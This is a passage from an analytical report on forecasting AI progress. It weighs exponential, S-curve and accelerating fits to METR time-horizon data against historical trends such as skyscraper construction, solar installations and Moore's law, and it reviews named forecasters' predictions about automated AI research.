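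Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the comparison of errors unfair because the fits optimized different things, and they accept that their small dataset allowed only in-sample tests. They say they want only to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not to establish a forecast of their own, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. In their conclusion they are less cautious and argue that the increase "is not exponential".

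The paper later became a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, with the more definite title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract repeats the claim that the inflection point has passed, keeps the modest aim, and mainly adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

### What happened next

The preprint came out on February 5, 2026, the same day that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026). The think tank wrote that the new models were "effectively debunking the paper in real time".

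METR took two more weeks to measure them. akimakimov (2026), in *AGI Progress Journal*, records the first results as 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 and 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex. In March, METR corrected the Opus 4.6 figure down to 11 hours and 59 minutes, which is still about 3.6 times the fitted ceiling.

Part of that gap comes from METR's new tasks, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Dividing Opus 4.6's horizon by 1.55 to remove the same effect leaves 7.7 hours, more than twice the ceiling. Cutting the original horizon by 60%, the largest correction for errors in task length that METR couldn't rule out, leaves 4.8 hours, which is still above the single S-curve's ceiling. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists the paper first among S-curves that forecasters declared too early.

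The two-part model is harder to check. It predicted a second inflection point in June 2026, but METR's original chart ended in May with Claude Mythos Preview, as Nguyen and Fithian note. The horizon can only roughly double after the reasoning curve passes its midpoint before it levels off, because the base curve should already be nearly flat. METR's November update found that the horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months. This is evidence against the forecast, although the new tasks make it hard to compare horizons before and after June.

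Like any new record, these results rule out only lower ceilings. A 12-hour horizon rules out a ceiling of three hours but not one of 300 hours.

### What a good fit can show

METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve to its own data. First, it says a logistic curve fits poorly because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. This is too strong, because a logistic curve with a distant ceiling fits as well as an exponential. Second, it says small differences in the early data can yield "wildly different asymptotes", meaning ceilings. This argument is better, as the table of waiting times above shows. It also weakens the case for treating the exponential fit as evidence that no ceiling is near.

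*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this more directly. It fitted METR's task results with four different curves for ability over time: a straight line (which means an exponential horizon), two curves that could accelerate, and an S-curve with a ceiling. All four fitted about equally well, and the author estimated that they would also predict results left out of the fit about equally well. A METR researcher objected that data going back to 2019 would favor the straight line or something close to it. The author refitted the curves to all the data and found even smaller differences.

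Their forecasts were very different. On average, the straight line reached a horizon of one month in September 2028, and the fastest accelerating curve reached it in November 2027. The S-curve almost never reached it. The author also tried a curve that goes to infinity on a particular date, but the data didn't affect the estimate of that date. METR's results up to early 2026 therefore weren't enough to distinguish an imminent plateau from runaway acceleration.

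The unit on the vertical axis also affects whether growth has passed its inflection point, though not whether it has a ceiling. A logistic curve in hours has an inflection point at half its ceiling, but the logarithm of that curve has none and bends downwards from the start.

Measuring capability by task length can also create a false bend. Between 2023 and early 2025, the leading models progressed from two-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises with length. Slower growth afterwards might only mean that the models had reached lengths at which longer tasks are harder again.

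Ge and colleagues' curve failed, but much of their case still holds. METR's straight line explains 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, but so would a logistic curve with a ceiling 20 times the latest record, since the two would differ by at most 5% up to that record. Epoch AI also found a separate, steeper trend for reasoning models, which independently supports Ge and colleagues' idea that reasoning is a distinct source of growth. The straight line may well reflect a series of breakthroughs, with growth that would have levelled off after each one without the next.

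The leading models' horizon in November 2026 was about one work week. Suppose it is following an S-curve with a ceiling of 20 work weeks, or nearly five months of human work. Growth would now be only 5% slower than at the start, a difference far too small for METR to detect. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would reach its inflection point of ten work weeks in roughly early 2028, and could at most double after that.

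## What skyscrapers and other past trends suggest about AI

When forecasters can't tell from a curve how long it will keep rising, they can look at how other long trends ended, starting with skyscrapers. The comparison below between skyscrapers and AI training runs is original analysis that combines figures from Auerbach and Wan with figures from Epoch AI, since neither source makes the comparison.

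### Towers and training runs

Skyscraper completions and training compute have both followed log-linear trends for long stretches, and money has limited both more than physics has. According to Auerbach and Wan, engineers have known how to build a mile-high tower since the mid-twentieth century, but nobody has built one because it would be unlikely to make a profit. A taller building needs more elevators, which take up floor space that could earn rent. The Jeddah Tower's developers planned a mile-high tower with 330 floors, then cut the height by more than a third after the Great Recession. In 2024, cost rather than hardware kept AI developers from building much larger models. Both trends also depend on lenders, investors and governments, who can change their minds quickly.

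The differences are just as important.

| | Skyscrapers | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Growth per year | 8% | 5× |
| Doubling time | 9 years | 5.2 months |
| Time to grow 174-fold | 67 years | 3.2 years |
| Typical construction time | 5.8 years | about 2 years (one-gigawatt data center) |
| Growth of the trend in that time | 1.6× | 25× |
| Builders | Developers in 258 cities | A handful of companies |
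| Why records rise | More towers | Larger training runs |

Yearly skyscraper completions grew 8% a year between 1950 and 2017, which amounts to about 174-fold growth (1.08⁶⁷), or 7.4 doublings. Training compute grows by the same factor in a little over three years. It has grown roughly 10,000-fold since 2020, an increase that would take skyscraper completions 120 years at 8% a year. The AI trend has therefore already gone through more doublings than the skyscraper trend did.

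The faster something grows, the sooner it reaches a fixed limit. If some resource allowed another 100-fold increase, skyscraper construction would use it up in 60 years and training compute in less than three. Over 60 years, the limit can rise. For example, the world's urban population doubled between 1985 and 2018, which gave developers many more people to build for. But power grids and chip factories can't expand 100-fold in three years.

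The timing of an outside interruption, such as a credit squeeze or a new law, doesn't depend on how many doublings a trend has completed. The skyscraper slowdown came mostly from such interruptions. Fast growth doesn't make them more likely in a given year, but it makes the lost growth much larger. Two years without growth would leave skyscraper completions 14% below their trend and training compute 96% below its trend.

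The number of builders should also affect how steady a trend is. If 240 towers a year were independent projects, chance alone would move the yearly total by only about 6%, whereas one AI company's decision can delay the next record training run by months. Having many builders protected skyscraper construction less than Auerbach and Wan expected, because many relied on the same lenders and answered to the same government. The leading AI companies also share investors and a chip manufacturer. However, only one company needs to keep spending to set a new compute record.

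The record for training compute depends much more directly on rising budgets than the record for building height does. In Auerbach and Wan's model, the world's tallest building gets taller because developers complete more buildings. Doubling the number of very tall towers raises the record's expected height above the 225-meter threshold by about 15% (2^0.2). Most of those towers are ordinary projects that can earn back their cost, and the record can keep rising slowly even if yearly completions stay flat. A new compute record, however, requires someone to pay for a larger training run each time, no matter how many runs of the same size have been completed.

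### Jumps above the trend

Trends can also break upwards. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* is part of a study of how often technologies jump ahead of their past rate of progress. It calculates how many years of progress at the earlier rate each new record height represented. In each of four series, including the tallest structures ever built and the tallest buildings, it finds five to eight jumps of more than ten years.

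| Year | Structure | Height | Years ahead of trend | Series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Eiffel Tower | 300 m | about 10,000 | All structures |
| 1908 | Singer Building | 187 m | 383 | Buildings |
| 1931 | Empire State Building | 381 m | 10 | Buildings |
| 1963 | KVLY-TV mast | 629 m | 20 | All structures |
| 2004 | Taipei 101 | 509 m | 13 | Buildings |
| 2010 | Burj Khalifa | 828 m | 90 | Buildings |

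The Eiffel Tower's figure is so large because the earlier trend was almost flat. Between Lincoln Cathedral in 1311 and the Washington Monument in 1884, no builder set an all-time record. The Eiffel Tower was only 54 years ahead of the trend in the tallest freestanding structures still standing at the time.

Measuring jumps in years of growth makes them look rare in any fast-growing field. The Burj Khalifa is 63% taller than Taipei 101. A training run 63% larger than the previous record would be less than four months of growth, and a ten-year jump would require a run almost ten million times as large as the record. The frequency of jumps in building heights therefore can't be applied to AI. The method also counts only sudden rises, so the 573 years without a new record after Lincoln Cathedral don't count as a break in the trend.

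### Airspeed, clock speed and Moore's law

Three other trends show how differently long runs of growth can end.

| Trend | Start | Later level | Average growth per year | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed record | 41 km/h (1906) | 3,530 km/h (1976) | 6.6% | No increase |
| Clock speed of Intel's processors | 5 MHz (1978) | 3.8 GHz (2004) | 29% | About 2.5% a year to 2024 |
| Transistors on a leading chip | 2,300 (1971) | 80 billion (2022) | 41% | Still rising |

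Physical limits and money both played a part in the first two cases. Airlines, for example, cared more about saving fuel than about speed. The 1973 US ban on civil supersonic flight over land can't explain the plateau in the speed record, because the fastest aircraft are military. Chipmakers found that higher clock speeds produced too much heat and often brought little benefit, because other parts of the computer had become the bottleneck. When buyers' priorities change, the trend line gives no sign of it beforehand.

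The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 25 times between Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 and Nvidia's H100 in 2022, almost exactly the Moore's law rate of one doubling every two years. The growth continued even though engineers had been predicting the law's end since well before 2003, when Gordon Moore himself gave a lecture called "No Exponential Is Forever". Part of the increase came from making chips larger rather than transistors smaller.

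Processor clock speeds stalled while transistor counts on the same chips kept doubling. Similarly, the parameter counts of AI models stopped growing while their capability kept rising. A forecaster who asks whether "progress" will continue may therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which measure of the technology they use.

### Solar power

Until this year, solar power was the standard example of experts predicting a plateau too soon. The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes long-range projections in its yearly World Energy Outlook. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the IEA raised its starting point each year to match the latest installations, then projected that installations would stay at that level. In 2018 its baseline scenario had them declining steadily until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). By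 2025 they had risen about sixfold.

pv magazine reports that a study of every World Energy Outlook from 1993 to 2022 found these forecasters' projections largely accurate for total energy demand but much too low for renewables, particularly solar. Installed solar capacity passed one terawatt in 2022 and three terawatts in early 2026, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026).

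*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks solar forecasts second among plateaus predicted too early, and says that the amount of solar power deployed grows at the same rate every year, which is no longer true. Øvrebø (2026) reports in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* that the IEA now expects 547 gigawatts (GW) of new solar capacity in 2026, down 14% from 634 GW in 2025. The research firm BloombergNEF expects 556 GW. In August it still forecast 649 GW, so it overestimated growth with only four months of the year left.

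China is the main cause. BloombergNEF expects installations there to fall from 383 GW to 243 GW, according to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026). Chinese developers used to receive fixed payments for their electricity and now have to compete on price. Several large markets also have more solar power at midday than their grids can use, so operators have to switch panels off more often.

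The pattern resembles that of skyscrapers. In both industries, China accounted for about 60% of recent construction, a change in Chinese policy or credit conditions reduced construction worldwide, and the total stock kept growing after new construction fell. Even 547 GW of new capacity would add about 18% to a stock of three terawatts.

The IEA partly anticipated this. In October 2025 it expected installations to slow slightly between 2026 and 2028, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). Its next World Energy Outlook included a scenario based on existing policies in which yearly additions stay near their 2024 level, pv magazine reports. But the IEA has forecast a plateau every year, so it would eventually be right, and anyone who relied on its 2018 forecast would have missed most of the industry's growth.

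The fall may also be temporary. The IEA and BloombergNEF both expect growth to resume in 2027, but more slowly than before. Their forecasts for 2030 are 632 GW and 658 GW, which would return installations to roughly their 2025 level.

### A random walk with drift

Famous cases can't show how often trends continue, because people remember the surprising ones. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) instead collected the costs of 66 products, from transistors and solar panels to polyester and Japanese beer. They then tested how well simple extrapolation would have predicted the costs of the 53 products whose costs had clearly fallen.

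Their model is a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift (the average yearly change) and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. Without the shocks, this is an ordinary exponential trend. With them, it is a random walk, in which a bad year moves the starting point for every year that follows. Auerbach and Wan instead assumed that skyscraper completions scatter around a line, so a bad year has no effect on the next one and completions return to the line.

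To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take the latest value and add τ times the average change over the past m years. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate, and τ independent shocks have a combined variance of K²τ. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, because it is an average of only m noisy changes. Its variance is K²/m, and projecting it τ years ahead multiplies this by τ². Adding the two gives

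expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

before a correction for short histories. With 20 years of data, a ten-year forecast has an expected squared error of 15K² and a 20-year forecast 40K². Once the horizon is longer than the history, the uncertain slope contributes more than the new shocks do.

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from each possible past date, using the previous five yearly changes to estimate the drift, and compared them with what happened. This produced more than 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size because good and bad years tend to come in runs. At long horizons progress was slightly slower than forecast, though the bias was not statistically significant for horizons of up to 11 years. They concluded that trends sometimes break,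 but not often or badly enough to make extrapolation useless.

Farmer and Lafond's sample probably makes trends look more dependable than they are. They dropped 13 products whose costs hadn't fallen significantly over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A technology whose costs fell for years and then rose again could be excluded for the same reason. Many of the chemical series also come from a book published in 1972, so they end before the oil crisis.

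Knowing more about the cause of a trend did little to improve forecasts. Wright's law predicts costs from cumulative production instead of the date, which seems more sensible if manufacturers learn by producing. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that it was only slightly more accurate than extrapolation over time, and that the two methods usually erred in the same direction. This is to be expected while production grows exponentially, because cumulative production and the date then carry almost the same information. The forecasts would differ if production growth slowed, so the choice of method would matter most for AI if growth in compute slowed.

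### Applying the model to towers and compute

Farmer and Lafond studied costs rather than skyscrapers or AI training runs, so applying their formula here is this report's own rough extension. With the later counts for 2017 to 2024, the yearly change in the logarithm of skyscraper completions had a standard deviation of about 0.21. Given 67 years of history, the formula puts the standard error of an eight-year forecast at 0.63. Growth of 8% a year would have raised the logarithm by 0.62 over those eight years, or about one standard error, but completions hardly changed.

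The shortfall was therefore only about one standard error. If completions follow a random walk, eight flat years could easily happen by chance, and the underlying growth rate could still be 8%. This probably understates how unusual the plateau is, because K comes from those same years and some of the swings were caused by delays that moved towers from one year to the next.

For 2050, one standard error is a factor of more than four in either direction, so the plausible range around the estimate of about 3,000 completions that year would run from roughly 700 to 13,000. Auerbach and Wan's published standard error was only 17% of their total, mostly because they assumed that construction returns to its trend line after every bad year.

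Training compute is harder to treat this way because nobody has a long series of yearly values. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies have larger shocks, with K at about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. Fivefold annual growth is a rate of 1.61 in natural logarithms, which gives a K of 1.24. A four-year forecast based on six years of data would have a standard error of 3.2, or a factor of about 25, while the expected growth would be 625-fold.

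An error of a factor of 25 is large, but at fivefold annual growth it equals only two years of growth. Because K rises with the rate of improvement, the error measured in years is similar for fast and slow technologies. A forecaster could be badly wrong about the size of training runs in 2030 and still be right to within a couple of years about when they reach a given size. The calculation also extrapolates well beyond the data, because DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the sample, improved at only about half the rate assumed here.

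### The rule that a trend lasts as long again

Farmer and Lafond's method needs a series of past values. Lindy's law needs only the trend's age, and its formula follows from one assumption.

Suppose that a trend lasts D years in total and that someone comes across it at a random moment, when it is t years old. The fraction of its life that has passed, t/D, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next s years if D is less than t + s, which is the same as saying that t/D is greater than t/(t + s). The chance of that is

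P(ends within s) = 1 − t/(t + s) = s/(t + s)

The median remaining life equals the age, but the average is infinite, because the formula leaves a small chance of enormously long durations.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* illustrates the idea with a geyser. If the geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour would be an extraordinary coincidence. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, the formula gives an 86% chance (60/70) of an eruption in the next hour.

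In 2017 the skyscraper trend was 67 years old, so under the rule it had an 11% chance (8/75) of ending within eight years. If the flat completions since then count as an end, the outcome was unlikely by that estimate but not extraordinary.

The skyscraper plateau is a single miss for Lindy's law, so it is weak evidence against the rule. The plateau was 4.7 times as likely under a rival rule that gives every trend, whatever its age, an even chance of ending within eight years. But continued growth would have been 1.8 times as likely under Lindy's law, so a few trends that continued would be enough to cancel the miss. Testing the rule properly would require a large set of trends, chosen before anyone knew how they turned out.

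The rule applies to plateaus too. By late 2026 the plateau in skyscraper completions was about nine years old, so the rule gives it an even chance of lasting until 2035. Plateaus can also end without warning. In 1883 the height record had stood for 572 years, and the rule would have given a 0.2% chance of it being broken the following year, but the Washington Monument broke it in 1884.

### Objections to the rule

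The 11% estimate for skyscrapers depends on dating the start of the trend to 1950. Completions grew much faster in the decade before 2017, at about 17% a year. Someone who treated that boom as a separate trend would have given it a 44% chance (8/18) of ending within eight years.

The choice of start date matters even more for AI. The essay measures a trend's age from when it last changed shape, and AI capability growth appears to have sped up in 2024.

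| What counts as the start | Age in late 2026 | Chance of an end within 2 years | Within 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning becomes popular (2012) | 14 years | 13% | 22% |
| The essay's usual date (2019) | 7 years | 22% | 36% |
| Current growth rate of compute (2020) | 6 years | 25% | 40% |
| Faster growth in capability (2024) | 2.7 years | 43% | 60% |

These rows cover more than one event. The first gives the chance that more than a decade of rapid progress ends. The last gives the chance that the current pace of improvement changes, which could mean a further speedup. The 13% isn't the probability of slower growth, so it doesn't contradict a forecast that growth will slow.

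The rule is meant for trends that nobody understands, but forecasters understand a good deal about compute. Training runs will probably stop getting longer around 2027, and the leading labs can't keep taking a larger share of the world's chips much beyond 2029. Both are reasons to expect compute growth to slow sooner than the rule implies. They are much weaker reasons to expect capability to level off, since better algorithms and training methods also improve capability.

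The essay's list of mistakes contains only cases where forecasters predicted a plateau too early. Besides solar power and the S-curve fitted to METR's data, it includes the United Nations' projections, which kept expecting falling birth rates to level off. The opposite list would be easy to make. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time for compute broke down soon after publication, skyscraper completions stopped growing, and US experts underestimated the cost of nuclear power by a factor of about three for decades, according to Farmer and Lafond. Solar power now belongs on both lists. A forecaster couldn't use either list to work out how often trends of a given age continue.

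### Stacked S-curves

People who favor extrapolation often argue that a trend can continue even if sceptics are right about every limit. In their account, each driver of growth runs out, as the sceptics predicted, but a new one takes over and the quantity people care about keeps growing roughly as before. This makes the long exponential a series of S-curves, one for each driver.

On this view, forecasters overestimate obstacles because they can see today's obstacles but not the solutions that nobody has invented yet. The driver they identify for a trend is often just the current response to a stronger incentive, such as the profit from better chips. If that incentive remains, people will look for another method when one stops working. Simple extrapolation can therefore predict better than a detailed analysis of bottlenecks, even when the analysis is correct.

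Critics object that the flat stretches between one S-curve and the next could last any length of time. AI went through two "winters", periods of reduced funding and interest that people usually date to 1974–1980 and 1987–2000. Defenders answer that a chart of the strength of chess programs shows no sign of either winter, so progress may continue even when enthusiasm falls. But chess is only one measure, and chess programs benefited from improvements in computer speed that the winters did little to stop.

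Another objection is that "trends usually continue" means little until someone says which trends. Anyone who extended Spain's economic growth from before 2009 through the following decade would have been badly wrong. Exponential growth also can't continue forever. Something that multiplies fivefold a year would grow by a factor of about 10⁸⁰ in 114 years, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Defenders of extrapolation accept this and claim only that a forecaster should give the simple extrapolation some weight alongside any theory of what drives the trend. Few critics would disagree, so the dispute is about how much weight to give it.

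The precedents don't clearly show whether AI's exponential trends will continue or saturate. Transistor counts kept rising through many changes of manufacturing method. But nobody paid for the next generation of fast aircraft engines, and no region has replaced China since its skyscraper boom faded.

AI has already switched successfully to a new source of growth at least once, from larger models to reasoning. Because AI grows so much faster than skyscraper construction, a delay before the next switch would matter much more. If skyscraper completions, which grow about 8% a year, stalled for five years before a new source of growth arrived, they would end up about a third below their trend, and growing at 9.5% a year would close the gap in about 28 years. A quantity that grows fivefold a year would be at 4% of its trend after a two-year stall, and would have to grow 25-fold a year to catch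 up within two more years.

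## What forecasters expected and how they fared

Forecasters mostly agree on how fast AI capability has grown, but they disagree about what causes the growth, and so about whether the doubling time will stay constant, shorten or lengthen. Forecasters in all three groups have made predictions specific enough to check, although most of the checks cover only 2025 and 2026.

### Steady exponential growth

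The simplest forecasts extend the existing trend. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, did this with METR's trend in September 2025 and predicted that models would be able to work alone for an eight-hour day by mid-2026. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes at the time, so his forecast required the horizon to double about every five months. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, roughly four months early.

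METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* estimated that AI agents may match human researchers on challenging months-long projects in under a decade if recent trends hold. That now looks cautious, at least for tasks that a program can check. Three months of human work is about 500 hours, which is 3.6 doublings above the work week that METR reported in November 2026. Models would reach 500 hours around the end of 2027 at 3.6 months per doubling, or in early 2029 at the original seven months. But these dates are for a 50% success rate on checkable tasks, which is still far from matching a researcher on a messy project.

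People who expect a straight line usually argue that many influences have roughly cancelled out for years, with some problems getting harder while tools get better and budgets rise. This would explain why the line has stayed straight through so many changes in how developers build models. But a good fit doesn't identify the causes, so it can't show which change would be large enough to bend the line. Two candidates are a slowdown in training compute after 2028 and AI taking over much of the research.

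### Doublings that get shorter

The AI Futures Project, a research group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, expects growth to be faster than exponential. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year. The forecast behind the scenario gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

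If the first doubling takes T₀ and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take

t = T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

As n increases, (1 − α)ⁿ approaches zero and t approaches T₀/α. With the forecast's central values of T₀ = 4.5 months and α = 10%, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

| Doublings | Increase in horizon | Months if every doubling takes 4.5 | Months if each is 10% shorter |
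|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32× | 22.5 | 18.4 |
| 10 | 1,024× | 45 | 29.3 |
| 20 | about 1 million× | 90 | 39.5 |
| 40 | about 1 trillion× | 180 | 44.3 |

Critics objected that on this curve the present level of AI barely affects the forecast. From the forecast's starting point, an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, the horizon takes 37 months to reach ten years of human work. From a starting point a thousand times lower, less than one second, it takes 42 months. The result depends almost entirely on T₀, the first doubling time, and α, the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The original forecast fixed α at 10% without any range of uncertainty. With an α of 5%, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months instead of 45.

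The main argument for shorter doublings is that very long tasks need few skills that shorter ones don't. A 10% reduction with each doubling implies that going from one week to one year is about half as hard as going from one hour to one week, since each step is roughly six doublings. Cotra similarly argues that debugging one failing test is hard to split between several people, but software teams routinely split a month-long project into pieces. If most long projects are bundles of shorter ones, an agent that reliably finishes 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size.

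Cotra doubts that splitting long projects into smaller tasks will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Critics add that models have far fewer examples of year-long projects to learn from than of week-long ones.

An AI better than people at everything could still have a finite horizon, because METR measures how often a model succeeds, not whether it does better than a person. A superhuman model that failed half of all ten-year projects would have a horizon of ten years. This counters another argument that the horizon must eventually become infinite, which is that such an AI should be able to finish a task of any length.

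Past measurements give little support to a superexponential curve. One critic thought it unreasonable to give such a fit to METR's data even 5% of the weight. In Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves, a one-time change of pace fitted the data at least as well as continuous acceleration. Part of the recent speedup may also come from companies releasing models sooner after training. OpenAI reportedly held GPT-4 for seven months after its initial training, while xAI released Grok 3 after about one. The two releases were 23 months apart, but on those figures the initial training runs finished 29 months apart, so a chart of release dates would overstate the pace by about a quarter.

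The project's forecasters say their case rests mainly on the conceptual arguments, and they now also rely less on time horizons. Their December 2025 model used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an "automated coder" would need. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. By August 2026, the forecasters considered this use of time horizons a serious weakness, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does.

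They now give the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one would then grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

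The inputs are weak, however. Anthropic employees' estimates of their uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the first figure is a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. An earlier METR study measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this was probably too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would delay the forecast arrival of the automated coder by a year, to May 2029.

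### AI speeding up AI research

Progress would also accelerate if AI did more of the research that improves AI. The best evidence that this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees, and concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

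METR's estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that different ways of analyzing the benchmarks give a wider range, from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other labs lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that this figure is lower because Anthropic's older scores may be too low or because other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

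METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, and it thinks factors other than AI mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up competitors.

METR's time horizons don't yet show the same speedup. If the index is rising twice as fast, horizons should be doubling in half the time. Instead, the doubling time was about 110 days in the November update, compared with 89 days since 2024 on the tasks METR used in January. The comparison is loose, because the tasks changed and the horizons are for models from several developers, but it doesn't independently confirm that the pace of progress has doubled.

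The AI Futures Project nevertheless changed its forecasts substantially. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI (1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9). Three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive forecast had given a speedup that large by November less than a 4% chance.

Their forecast concerns a "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of this happening before 2029. In November, all the authors expected it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

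They used several methods to reach these dates. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run, gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and employees' estimates of how much AI helps their own work give mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from keeping only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026.

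That last result is the most fragile. The futures that had a probability below 4% in the model mostly have extreme assumptions, which is also why they lead to an early date. If METR's figure for all labs is closer to the truth, 80% of the extra 0.4 would be a speedup of only 1.3-fold. The other methods depend less on METR's estimate, but most rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

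The same METR result helped change the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he had thought this was most of a decade away. AI's progress in mathematics also influenced him, because much of AI research likewise consists of problems whose answers are easy to check.

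### Reasons to expect slower growth

In 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against extrapolating from past gains in scale, partly because scaling laws don't predict which new abilities a model will have. They also expected developers to run short of good training text, and noted that developers were already under pressure to make models smaller. They were right about model size, at least for the next year or so. But the record time horizon has since risen from minutes to about a week, largely because developers found other uses for compute.

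Narayanan's position in 2026 is mainly about how quickly AI changes the economy. In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he takes seriously the possibility that self-improving AI will break with the past, but argues that no lab milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. His argument could hold even if the time horizon keeps growing exponentially, so METR's chart can't refute it.

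Other forecasters expected the gains from reinforcement learning to fade. While reinforcement learning used only a few percent of a model's training compute, as in DeepSeek's R1-Zero, developers could increase it tenfold without using much more compute in total. A second tenfold increase would require well over the compute used for pretraining. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total compute. On this reasoning, some forecasters in early 2026 expected the doubling time to return to seven months by the end of 2026 or during 2027.

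It hadn't done so by November. The later version of the forecast could still be right. If horizons doubled every 3.5 months for two years and then slowed to doubling every seven months, they would remain about 11 times as long as if they had doubled every seven months throughout.

Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation, the latest among the forecasters here. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), recorded in November, he and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI so efficiently that progress accelerates greatly even with a fixed supply of chips. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%.

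Erdil is sceptical of such a takeoff because the feedback would have to continue through many orders of magnitude of improvement before it fizzled out, and the evidence so far covers only its beginning. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is also sceptical. The best objection to both is that a doubling of progress at one leading lab within a year, if METR is right, is what the early part of a takeoff would look like, though a one-time gain from better tools would look the same.

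Erdil doesn't expect a plateau. He predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. So a forecaster can expect rapid progress next year and still think full automation is 14 years away, because so many kinds of work remain to be automated.

### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of that year. Their answers are the largest set of forecasts that can now be checked. Most respondents had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared the median answers with what happened.

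| Measure | Level when people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
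| Americans who name technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, given how much the scores rose. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was off by less than one point after a rise of almost 39. The largest miss was on Cybench, where many respondents thought labs would avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny.

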